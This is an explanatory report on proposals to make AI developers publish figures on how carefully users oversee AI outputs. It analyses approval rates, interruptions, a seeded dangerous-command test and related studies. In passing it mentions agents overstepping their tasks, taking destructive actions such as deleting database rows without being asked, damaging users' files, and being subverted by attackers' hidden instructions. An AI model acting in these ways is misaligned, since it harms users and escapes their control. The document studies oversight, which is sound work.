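# Should AI developers be required to report how carefully users oversee outputs?

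## What would be reported, and why would anyone want it?

Companies that build AI systems can count, across millions of uses, how often people accept, question, correct or stop what those systems produce. An aggregate count like this is a user-oversight metric. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has voluntarily published several. Under a legal duty, AI companies would have to publish such figures at regular intervals, much as large social media platforms publish figures on the posts they take down.

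Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to fix a failing test. Claude Code is an agent, an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running code or sending messages. To fix the test, it has to run a command on the programmer's computer. In manual mode, it shows the command and waits for an answer before running it. The programmer can refuse, approve the command once, or approve it and tell the tool not to ask again about similar commands. The programmer clicks yes, and the command runs.

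According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can log that click and every other permission decision, with the time, the name of the tool, the word "accept" or "reject", and a code for where the decision came from. The code distinguishes a person's approval from a decision made automatically by the settings, without a prompt. An employer can collect these entries on its own servers. Anthropic's *Data usage* describes a separate feed that sends Anthropic usage patterns but no code or file paths, and is on by default for customers who use its service directly. Since Anthropic publishes approval rates, decisions like the programmer's evidently reach it in some form.

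Turning clicks into a published figure takes one division. The approval rate is the share of an agent's requests for permission that users accept:

approval rate = accepted requests ÷ (accepted requests + rejected requests)

The hard part of reporting an approval rate is deciding what to count. In a hypothetical month with 1,000,000 actions, the settings allow 700,000 automatically and users see the other 300,000. If users accept 291,000 and reject 9,000, the approval rate is 97%. Counting the automatic acceptances as approvals raises it to 99.1%. Permanent approvals also complicate the count, because the user clicks once and Claude Code normally logs later matching commands as decisions by the settings. A software update can change the rate too. Claude Code used to log a prompt that failed for technical reasons as a rejection by the user, and now logs it as an automatic decision.

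Programmers are also clicking to approve actions less often. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In this mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks the ones it rates as risky, and the tool returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. An approval rate for 2027 would therefore cover a different, and probably smaller, set of decisions than one for early 2026, even if it were defined the same way.

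A reporting law would have to specify who must file the report. Anthropic is the developer, the company that builds the model and often, as in this case, also sells products based on it. The programmer is the user, the person who gives the system its task and receives the output. The programmer's employer is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to others. Many deployers don't use a finished product like Claude Code. A bank might instead connect a model to its customer-service software through an API, the programming interface that lets other companies build a developer's model into their own products. The bank then designs the screen and decides whether to include an approve button.

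### Four kinds of figure

User-oversight metrics fall into four kinds, which differ in what they cost to collect and in how much they can establish.

Settings metrics measure how users have configured the system. The main one is the share of sessions with auto-approve on, which lets the agent act without asking before each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) put that share at roughly 20% for newer users of Claude Code and above 40% for very experienced ones. Developers can produce this number without anyone reading a conversation. But a setting only determines which checks are possible. Users may watch every line with auto-approve on, or click yes without reading when it is off.

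Action metrics count users' approvals, rejections, interruptions of an agent mid-task, and edits to what it wrote. One example is the 97% approval rate that Anthropic reports for Claude Code's permission prompts. Another is the interruption rate, though people interrupt for different reasons. In Anthropic's sample, users made 32% of interruptions to supply missing context or corrections, and 17% because the tool was slow, hanging or doing too much.

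A chatbot that answers a medical question has no approve button, so users' checking may be visible only in what they type next, such as a request for a source or a challenge to a step in the reasoning. Conversation metrics count these responses. For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic tracked 11 observable behaviours across thousands of chats. A person, or more likely another AI model, has to read the chats to label them. The metrics also miss checks made outside the chat, so a user who closes the window and phones a pharmacist is counted as not having checked.

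Test metrics come from experiments. In a seeded-error test, the experimenter inserts a known error or dangerous request among ordinary ones and records whether the reviewer catches it. The share caught is the detection rate. When Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers, they caught a dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Because the experimenter knows the right answer, the test can distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones who have the same approval rate. For example, if one prompt in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of prompts, but so does a reviewer who rejects one in a hundred at random. The drawback is that the setting is artificial, and people may take more or less care over their own projects.

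### Why the request goes to developers

Outsiders can see almost nothing of how users oversee AI outputs. On social media, researchers can read public posts. Nicholas (2024) points out in *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, that people mostly use general-purpose AI in private one-on-one exchanges, which leave little in public to study. The companies hold the logs and have been reluctant to share them even with vetted researchers, for reasons including user privacy and trade secrets.

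*Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) maps what each group along the supply chain knows: the hosts that make a model available, the providers that build applications on it, the users, and the people whom the use affects. Each group has different information, and even developers have only part of it. A developer that sells its own application is both host and provider, so it is the obvious party to ask first. OpenAI, like Anthropic, has the raw material for such reports. The logs of Codex, its coding agent, include approval decisions, and OpenAI uses them internally to investigate security alerts.

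Developers can see only part of this oversight, though. Claude Code's usage reporting is generally off by default for customers who reach the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, and users can turn it off elsewhere. When other companies build agents on its API, Anthropic can't reliably link separate requests into one session. If a bank employee later reviews the agent's work in the bank's own software, Anthropic may never know. A law that required only developers to report would produce fairly reliable figures for their own products and estimates for the rest.

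### From social media reports to AI

Developers would publish such figures in a transparency report, a regular public report in which a company gives figures on its own service and practices. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to Google, which began reporting government demands to remove content or hand over information in 2010. By 2021, 88 technology companies had published transparency reports.

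In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI companies should report how often their products produce harmful outputs. They asked how many people had used chatbots for self-diagnosis, how often the answers were wrong, and how often AI search engines defamed somebody, and answered each time, "We don't know." They wanted companies to define each category of harmful output, explain how they detect cases, report how often they occurred, and show whether countermeasures work. They thought this was feasible because estimating a frequency requires only a small sample of conversations. Software can pick out the chats on medical topics, and an expert can then judge whether the advice was wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that policymakers would have to require this reporting if companies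 did not do it voluntarily.

Their proposal comes close to user oversight without asking for figures on it. One of the harms they describe is over-reliance, as when a person acts on false legal or medical information, sometimes without verifying it despite knowing that it might be wrong. They point to research on automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without enough checking. Yet the number they request for this harm is the number of wrong answers, which measures how often users needed to check. How often users did check is a separate quantity, and the damage depends on both. If 5% of answers are wrong and users catch 60% of the wrong ones, 2% of all answers slip through as false beliefs. If users catch only 10%, the share is 4.5%. (The percentages are invented; nobody publishes the real pair.)

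A year later Bommasani and colleagues, including Narayanan and Kapoor, developed the idea into a full design for foundation models, the large general-purpose models beneath products such as ChatGPT. Like the better social media reports, these reports would gather information in one place, organise it under set headings and explain its context. The design also aimed to fix the faults of the social media reports. Outsiders should specify the contents, so that a company cannot report only what flatters it. Every company should use the same format and publish its method of calculation. The reports would cover the 100 indicators of the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, on which ten major developers had scored an average of 37 out of 100. A company that declined to answer an indicator would leave the field in place and, if possible, say why.

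None of the 100 indicators explicitly covers how users check outputs. The nearest are "usage reports", "feedback summary" and "monitoring mechanism". Bommasani and colleagues also compared their list with six government policies of the time and found that none required a feedback summary. One of the six, Canada's voluntary code, lists human oversight among its measures, but they found that it did not require usage reports either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced much of the list, with 55 completely new indicators. It covers the amount and nature of a model's use, and seven of its indicators concern how the developer monitors and mitigates risks after release, rather than how carefully users check outputs.

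*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (November 2026) makes a more direct request. It starts from the position that declaring human oversight does not prove it exists, and calls for verifying rejection and correction rates, the reasons for rejections and the time reviewers spend. This stops short of calling for the rates to be published. The paper also warns that a high correction rate need not mean good oversight, so the numbers have to be combined with reviews of individual cases.

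### The case for a duty and the case against

Supporters can start by pointing out how heavily regulators and companies already rely on human review. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes it a principle for agents, while acknowledging that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The early evidence on whether such review works is not reassuring. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a project of the University of Washington and Microsoft Research, reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People who reviewed the agent's work through the existing step-by-step display missed small but impactful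 errors. A regulator who requires human review, or a hospital that relies on it when buying a system, cannot currently find out whether the same thing happens in ordinary use, but developers could tell them, at least in part.

Opponents can answer that a duty to publish weak measures may be worse than no duty. An approval rate is easy to count but is a poor measure of care, and people will read it as a grade once it appears in an official report. More informative measures are more expensive, and conversation metrics require a person or program to go through private chats. Nicholas considers published summary statistics a small privacy risk, though he warns that companies can keep their methods opaque and use the reports for their own ends. Social media platforms needed substantial infrastructure for their reports, and Bommasani and colleagues note that some critics wonder whether the money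 would be better spent reducing risks directly. A developer may also use evidence of careless users to blame them for a harm, even when its own system made the error and its own design put hundreds of prompts in front of a tired person. Narayanan and Kapoor saw this problem in defamation, where someone falsely accused by a chatbot is not helped by the fact that a careful reader would have checked. Anthropic thinks it is too early for the law to require particular forms of oversight, such as human approval of every action. A duty to report would not require any particular form, but a company that knows its approval rate will be published has a reason to redesign its prompts to improve the number.

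## What do AI developers already publish about how users check outputs?

Between February and August 2026, Anthropic released five publications with figures on how people supervise Claude. Two are studies of agents and coding, one is a study of chats, and two are posts about Claude Code's auto mode. The approval rates come from the auto mode posts. Anthropic had a reason to include them there, because a high approval rate supports the case for replacing approval prompts with a classifier.

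### How people supervise Claude's agents

For its February study, Anthropic combined data from Claude Code and its API. In Claude Code it could follow whole sessions, and its samples included 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. (A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.) From the API it randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as editing a file or sending a message, and it had to judge each one in isolation. Privacy constraints kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data, so Claude did the labelling that required judgement, such as deciding why a user had interrupted.

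Full auto-approve rose from about 20% in users' first 50 sessions to over 40% by around their 750th. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic's explanation for both trends is that beginners check each action before it runs, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

That is a sensible way to supervise an agent and may well be what happens, but the evidence is indirect. The two published curves group users by experience, not by setting, so they don't show that the people who switched on auto-approve are the ones interrupting. Anthropic offers other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. And because Claude Code asked for approval by default at that time, some of the rise in auto-approve may come from users eventually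 changing the setting.

Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. Users supplied context or corrections in 32% of them and found Claude slow or excessive in 17%. In another 7% they had enough help to carry on alone, in 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their minds about the task. If the 32% holds for experienced users too, they step in to inform or correct the agent in roughly 3% of turns.

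The agent's own behaviour also affects how often users interrupt it. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users have less reason to interrupt an agent that asks at the right moment. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A regulator who saw only the fall in interventions might conclude that staff had stopped paying attention.

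The February study also measured how long the agent works in each turn before it stops. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Turn length alone doesn't show whether users watched the agent closely, since a user can do so even for 45 minutes.

On Anthropic's API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Claude labelled each call based on the surrounding text. When Anthropic checked the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right where it had found no human, but it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. For instance, a transcript may contain a user's message only because the agent is moderating it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The estimates could also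 be too low, because a customer may review the agent's work later in software that Anthropic can't see.

Even if accurate, the 73% figure would be a limited measure of oversight. It is a share of actions, so a long coding job with hundreds of file edits counts for far more than a short task in a hospital. "In some way" also seems loose enough to cover both a person who approves every step and one who checks occasionally. The breakdown by difficulty is more useful. Human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Some decline is unsurprising, because approving every step gets less practical as the steps multiply. Anthropic also found that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

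The second agent study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, dated October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and assigned each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each instruction set off about ten actions on average. The typical number was five for users the classifier rated as novices and twelve for those it rated as experts.

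These figures measure who makes decisions, not who checks the output. A user can leave every line of code to Claude and then test the result thoroughly. But the method behind the figures shows that Anthropic could come closer to measuring checking. To rate a user's expertise, a classifier uses what the user asks Claude to verify and whether the user tends to correct Claude or the other way round. Another classifier detects signs of failure, including the user pushing back on the output. So Anthropic already has software that identifies corrections and requests for verification in hundreds of thousands of sessions. It published the results as ratings of expertise and success, without reporting how often either behaviour occurred.

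### Permission prompts and settings

Anthropic published its approval rates with much less explanation. In March 2026, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. An August post put the figure at 97%. Neither post states how many prompts were counted, over what period, or how standing permissions were treated. Yet the March post lists the samples on which Anthropic tested its classifier: 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases of an agent overstepping, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The August post does the same for its experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

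Taken at face value, the two rates mean that refusals fell from 7% to 3% in five months. Users may have become less attentive, Claude may have proposed fewer objectionable commands, or the kinds of prompts that still reached users may have changed. If the published rates come from Claude Code's logs, the change in how it logs failed prompts may also explain some of the fall. Without a common definition and a stated period, nobody outside the company can treat 93% and 97% as a trend.

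Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before starting work, a much higher rate than for permission prompts. Anthropic infers that people scrutinise plans but approve permission prompts reflexively, and it is probably at least partly right. It says prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. But people may also reject a sound plan because they would like a different one, whereas they seldom have a reason to reject a routine command. The 39% may therefore reflect users' preferences as much as how carefully they check plans.

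The approval rate leaves out many actions because users' settings let them run without approval. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting certain shell commands run without asking. Some of these rules are narrow, but 5% of users had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python. Anthropic considers the second kind of rule practically equivalent to the first because a Python script can do almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

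The 25% can't be compared with February's range of 20% to 40% for auto-approve, so the two figures don't show whether use has changed. The 25% is based on the mode in which a session starts, across all users. The February range comes from curves that sort users by experience and cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

The August post also contains one measure of results in real work. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to data use, and had a model grade the harm in each from 0 to 10. With manual approval, 6.3% of these sessions contained an action of severity 7 or above, such as deleting rows from a live database, that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. In auto mode, 2.4% did. This comes closer than any approval rate to measuring what users let through. However, it covers only flagged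 sessions, so it gives no rate for ordinary ones, and it leaves out the dangerous actions that users refused. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

### Checking in chats

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (February 2026) analysed 9,830 conversations from one week of January 2026 on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. "Fluency" means skill in working with AI. The index uses a framework that two professors, Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller, developed with Anthropic. It lists 24 behaviours that mark safe and effective use, but only 11 are visible in a chat. The other 13, such as being honest about AI's part in a piece of work or thinking through the consequences of sharing it, happen elsewhere, and Anthropic concedes that these are arguably some of the most consequential.

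Three of the 11 behaviors amount to checking: noticing missing context, checking facts, and asking Claude to explain its reasoning. All three were less common in the 1,209 conversations in which Claude produced an artifact (Anthropic's term for output such as a document, a program or an interactive tool). Users also gave more instructions in those conversations.

| What the user did | Difference when Claude made an artifact (percentage points) |
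|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Provided examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several exchanges | +9.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |

One explanation is that polished work looks finished, so people stop asking questions. Anthropic also suggests that accuracy may matter less for some artifacts, such as a screen design, than for a legal analysis, or that users may check artifacts outside the chat, by running the program or showing the draft to a colleague. The last explanation is hard to dismiss for code, because running a program is the natural way to test it. The index therefore shows that people voice fewer doubts to Claude about artifacts, but it can't show whether they check artifacts less.

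Anthropic also found that users refined their work over several exchanges in 85.7% of the conversations. In those, users were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to spot missing context as in the rest. Anthropic recommends staying in the conversation for this reason, but notes that the link is only a correlation. Length alone could produce some of the difference, because the index records only whether each behaviour occurred, and a longer conversation gives users more chances to show it.

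The choice of sample matters more for a reporting duty. The index covers only conversations with several exchanges, so it leaves out people who ask one question, take the answer and leave. Those are the users a regulator worried about automation bias would want to count. Anthropic also thinks its sample leans towards early adopters who are comfortable with AI. It presents the index as a baseline for that group and plans to compare new users with experienced ones later.

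### What other developers disclose

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft also publish figures and accounts of how people use their systems. *A Framework to Characterize Reporting on Generative AI Use* (Balayn, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 111 documents, from marketing pages to technical reports, published by these four companies, Anthropic and the research non-profit AI2. Three of the five co-authors work at Microsoft Research, so they were reviewing some of their own employer's documents.

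Several of the quoted statements concern adoption. OpenAI reported that 28% of employed American adults use ChatGPT at work, up from 8% in 2023, and that over 98% of adviser teams at the bank Morgan Stanley actively use an assistant built on its models. The 98% includes teams whether or not their advisers verify the assistant's answers. Google reported availability rather than use, announcing that people in more than 200 countries and territories could use its research tool, NotebookLM. OpenAI's later publication *Signals*, which *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) cites, also has adoption as its stated subject.

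A few outside studies address oversight more directly. In its February study, Anthropic cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which found that deployed agents tend to be simple and supervised by humans. It also cites Sarkar (2025), which found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by an agent. That fits the rise of auto-approve among experienced Claude Code users. In both cases, experienced developers may trust the agent too readily, or they may ask for things that it does well.

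The share of code suggestions that users accept is the counterpart to Claude Code's approval rate, and Balayn and colleagues list the acceptance or rejection of suggestions among the kinds of behavioural evidence that a company can report. But the two rates should be interpreted differently. Rejecting a suggested line of code takes no effort, because the programmer just keeps typing, and may only express a preference, whereas refusing an agent's request for permission holds up the task. A coding assistant with, say, a 30% acceptance rate and an agent with a 97% approval rate could therefore have equally careful users.

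OpenAI could produce settings metrics much like Anthropic's, since Codex has an Auto-review mode and a Full Access mode. Anthropic commissioned tests that compared these modes with Claude Code's by measuring how often an attacker's hidden instructions succeeded against each tool. The tests didn't measure how many Codex users work in each mode, which only OpenAI's usage data can show.

### How much the industry reports about use

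Balayn and colleagues studied what kinds of information companies give about AI use and how the companies obtain it. They sorted statements by seven questions: who uses AI, which system, where, when, what for, why and how. Checking would fall under "how", which covers the way people interact with a system. The documents contained a good deal about prompts and about what people do with outputs afterwards, but the reviewers found nothing on the difficulties users run into or how satisfied they are. They also found no document that reported unintentionally harmful use by ordinary people, which would seem to include acting on a wrong answer without checking it.

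The methods were often weak or unstated. Only 11 of the 111 documents contained a large-scale analysis of usage logs, the kind Anthropic's agent studies required. In 34% of the documents the company stated no method, and in another 18% it described the method ambiguously. For interactions with AI, documents were about twice as likely to describe potential uses (80%) as actual ones (39%). Direct observations of users usually covered a single session or a few days.

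Balayn and colleagues also found that companies had inferred users' motives from logs without enough evidence. In one study of students, Anthropic described short, direct conversations as those in which the user wanted an answer as quickly as possible. The length of a conversation doesn't establish that motive, because a student might stop after one answer for other reasons. Approval rates are easy to misinterpret in the same way.

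The review's collection ends in 2025, so it doesn't include Anthropic's approval rates or the Fluency Index. When the researchers built their framework, they excluded documents mainly about autonomous agents, the setting where approvals and interruptions arise. They also removed repetitive documents to keep the number manageable, so the percentages describe a varied selection of what the six developers published, not all of it.

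More recent work suggests that reporting on use has improved at some companies. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops guidance for AI companies, assessed 13 organisations in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), using more than 150 documents. The report rates the leading organisations' progress as "significant" in sharing usage information and "moderate" in sharing user feedback. Its summary is inconsistent about the rest of the field, rating progress on usage information as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another.

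In its report, Partnership on AI calls the public data on AI's impacts scattered and incomplete. People can learn more than ever about what AI is used for and how it may affect jobs, but they can't learn how common harms and serious incidents are. Partnership on AI also concludes that companies which host their own services can track how and why people use their models without compromising privacy, a finding that favours a reporting duty.

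*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the most systematic comparison of companies, gave 13 developers an average of about 41 out of 100 in December 2025, down from 58 in 2024. Some of the fall reflects a new, stricter list of indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The most opaque topics included usage data, the effects of models after release, training data and computing power. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that the 13 companies share "little to no information" about the environmental or societal impact of their models.

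None of the indicators covers how users check outputs, so IBM could earn its 95 points without publishing any figures on it. The "feedback mechanisms" indicator covers whether users can submit feedback and whether the company summarises it. The "oversight mechanism" indicator covers whether a body inside or outside the company reviews important issues before a model's release.

Participation in the index also shows how fragile voluntary reporting is. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74% in 2024. Microsoft declined to take part. Anthropic submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers compiled one from public information. A few months later, Anthropic began to publish the oversight figures above. The company is evidently willing to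 disclose information, but it chooses what to disclose and in what form.

### What the published figures leave out

None of these publications gives a detection rate for users in ordinary work. To calculate one, a company would have to know how many bad outputs or dangerous actions its system presented to users and how many of those the users stopped. Anthropic doesn't break down its approval rates by risk, so readers can't tell whether the 3% of prompts that users refused were for dangerous commands or harmless ones. The posts also leave out how long users looked at a prompt before answering and why they refused, both of which *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* asks companies to verify. The time would probably be easier to add than the reasons, since a company would only need to record when a prompt appeared and when the user answered it.

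Anthropic doesn't yet publish any of these figures regularly either. It says it plans to repeat the agent study and track fluency over time, but so far each study covers its own period and uses its own definitions. It has published only one of the figures twice, the approval rate, which is also the least documented.

Most of the evidence also comes from software, where checking is unusually easy because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic warns that checking habits may differ in law, medicine or finance, where verifying an answer can take as much expertise as producing it. Nearly half of the tool calls on its API came from software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few percent. The June study includes lawyers, managers and scientists, but only as users of a coding tool. It compares how often they succeed but gives no figures on how often they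 check.

The June study and the main Claude Code figures from February cover interactive sessions, in which a person is present to give instructions. People also start Claude Code from scripts and automated pipelines, with nobody there to answer a prompt. Anthropic says this non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity and that the company still has to develop a way to measure it.

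## Do these figures show whether users check carefully?

### Why an approval rate can't reveal care

Someone who answers permission prompts sees a mixture of dangerous and safe requests, and may reject either kind. Let p be the share of requests that are dangerous, h the share of those that the user rejects, and f the share of safe requests that the user rejects. Then:

approval rate = 1 − [p·h + (1 − p)·f]

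The user's care is mainly reflected in h, their detection rate. It also affects f, since a person who understands the requests will seldom refuse a harmless one by mistake. But the approval rate combines h and f with p, which depends on the agent and the task. If a company publishes only the approval rate, readers can't work out h or f from it.

Take 1,000 requests, 20 of them dangerous, and two invented users:

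| | Careful user | Careless user |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests rejected (of 20) | 18 | 2 |
| Safe requests rejected (of 980) | 10 | 26 |
| All requests rejected | 28 | 28 |
| Approval rate | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Dangerous requests approved | 2 | 18 |

The careless user approves nine times as many dangerous requests as the careful one, yet both users have the same approval rate. This can happen because dangerous requests are rare. If they make up 2% of all requests, catching all of them instead of none lowers the approval rate by only two percentage points. Refusing an extra 2% of harmless requests, perhaps because the user would have done the job differently, lowers it by about as much.

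A 97% approval rate means users rejected 3% of requests. If 10% of requests were dangerous, users caught at most three in ten of those. If 2% were dangerous, they could have caught all of them or none. Anthropic thinks most prompts are for safe, routine commands, and in that case the approval rate sets no useful limit on h.

The approval rate can also change while users' habits stay the same. Suppose a user always catches 90% of dangerous requests and refuses 1% of safe ones. If a better model reduces the dangerous share from 5% to 1%, this user's approval rate rises from about 94.5% to about 98%. A better model alone could therefore produce a rise about as large as the one between Anthropic's two posts, from 93% to 97%.

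Even h depends on what the prompt shows as well as on the user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a real decision (a few reports fall into both groups). The prompts displayed commands without showing what they would do to the files. For instance, a user could read every word of a routine-looking instruction to run a setup script and still approve something destructive, because approval authorises whatever code the script contains.

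### What happened when Anthropic planted a dangerous request

Measuring h requires knowing which requests are dangerous. Anthropic met this requirement in a seeded-error test published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

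Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so an approval never ran anything harmful. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command and 910 approved it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

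With this many participants, chance alone could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The decline over a session is harder to interpret because each tester met only one dangerous prompt, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. This hardly matters if the experimenters picked the moment of the swap at random, but Anthropic doesn't explain how the timing was set. If it wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start, rather than people who had grown tired.

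It also gives no figure for f, the share of harmless prompts that the same testers refused. Without f, 13.6% is hard to interpret, because people who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would have had the same result. If the testers refused harmless prompts at the 3% rate that Anthropic reports for all prompts in ordinary use, they were over four times as likely to refuse the dangerous prompt as a harmless one, so at least some of them were reading the prompts.

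If ordinary users also catch 13.6% of dangerous requests, and 1% of their requests are dangerous, then about 95% of the requests they refuse are harmless.

The 13.6% figure is not an estimate of what programmers catch in their own projects. The testers weren't working on their own code, so nothing they cared about could break, and some may reasonably have assumed that a destructive command would do no damage in a test environment. This may have made them less careful, but people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. Nobody has measured either effect.

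Anthropic also had an interest in a low score, because the test supported its switch to the auto mode classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The independent developer Simon Willison notes that the classifier still missed 11%, but he accepts the broader claim that constant requests for confirmation wear people out. His agreement is informed opinion, and a repeat of the test by a team with no commercial interest in the result would be better evidence.

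### Do other studies find the same thing?

The closest independent experiment is Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of work by an agent that sometimes went beyond its assigned task. Some participants approved each action, some relied on a model to review the actions, and some wrote their own rules in advance. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the participants' own rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and a human explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions as they came up. This is consistent with Anthropic's test, although both were simulations.

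The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. A company could therefore raise or lower its users' rejection rate by making rejection easier or harder.

Expertise helps in some settings. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) asked 20 professionals to think aloud while working on the same data-science hiring assessment with the same agent. Thinking aloud can reveal checks that people make in their heads, which logs don't record. Participants who delegated more finished more of the assessment but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task down and scrutinised the agent's output,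 even if that meant finishing less. But in medicine, *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI self-diagnosis, cites evidence that wrong recommendations from language models can sway even medically trained people who know AI well.

Other evidence suggests that professionals can be too sceptical. DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026) describes an experiment in which 372 Danish family doctors assessed the risk of a urinary tract infection. An AI diagnosis persuaded them less than an equally good rapid test did. They gave good information too little weight, though their rejection rate might have looked like evidence of care.

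*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) helps explain why results differ. Of the studies it reviews, nine found automation bias and four didn't. Five of the nine recruited online gig workers for tasks they had no stake in and knew nothing about. Another three of the nine gave experts a task like their real work and found much weaker bias. The four that found no bias also used experts on suitable tasks.

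This is a problem for Anthropic's test, because its participants were professionals but had no stake in the code. Programmers protecting their own work may well catch more than 13.6%. How much more is unclear, since judging a recommendation in one's own field differs from answering dozens of permission prompts a day.

Microsoft has also scored people against correct answers. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an agent that helps security analysts sort reported phishing emails. Analysts with the agent were 77% more accurate in their verdicts than the control group and found up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute. These results are useful, but they score the analyst and the agent together, so an analyst who always agreed with a very good agent would do well. To measure oversight, Microsoft would have to report separately how often analysts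 overruled the agent when it was wrong.

### What if there is no right answer?

A detection rate only makes sense where some outputs are wrong, but much expert work consists of choosing between defensible options. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied how far experts defer to an agent on such choices.

Fifty analysts with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what caused what, worked with Claude Code for about an hour. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend whether to expand or end the programme. This involved four choices of method. For example, they could measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and they could count every farm equally or give more weight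 to farms that produced more.

For each participant and each question, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The participants didn't know that the agent had been told to take a side.

Participants went with the agent's side on 86% of the four analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade-press account of the trial, participants who had already taken a position switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed. The coin flip had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's leanings on the four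 earlier questions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

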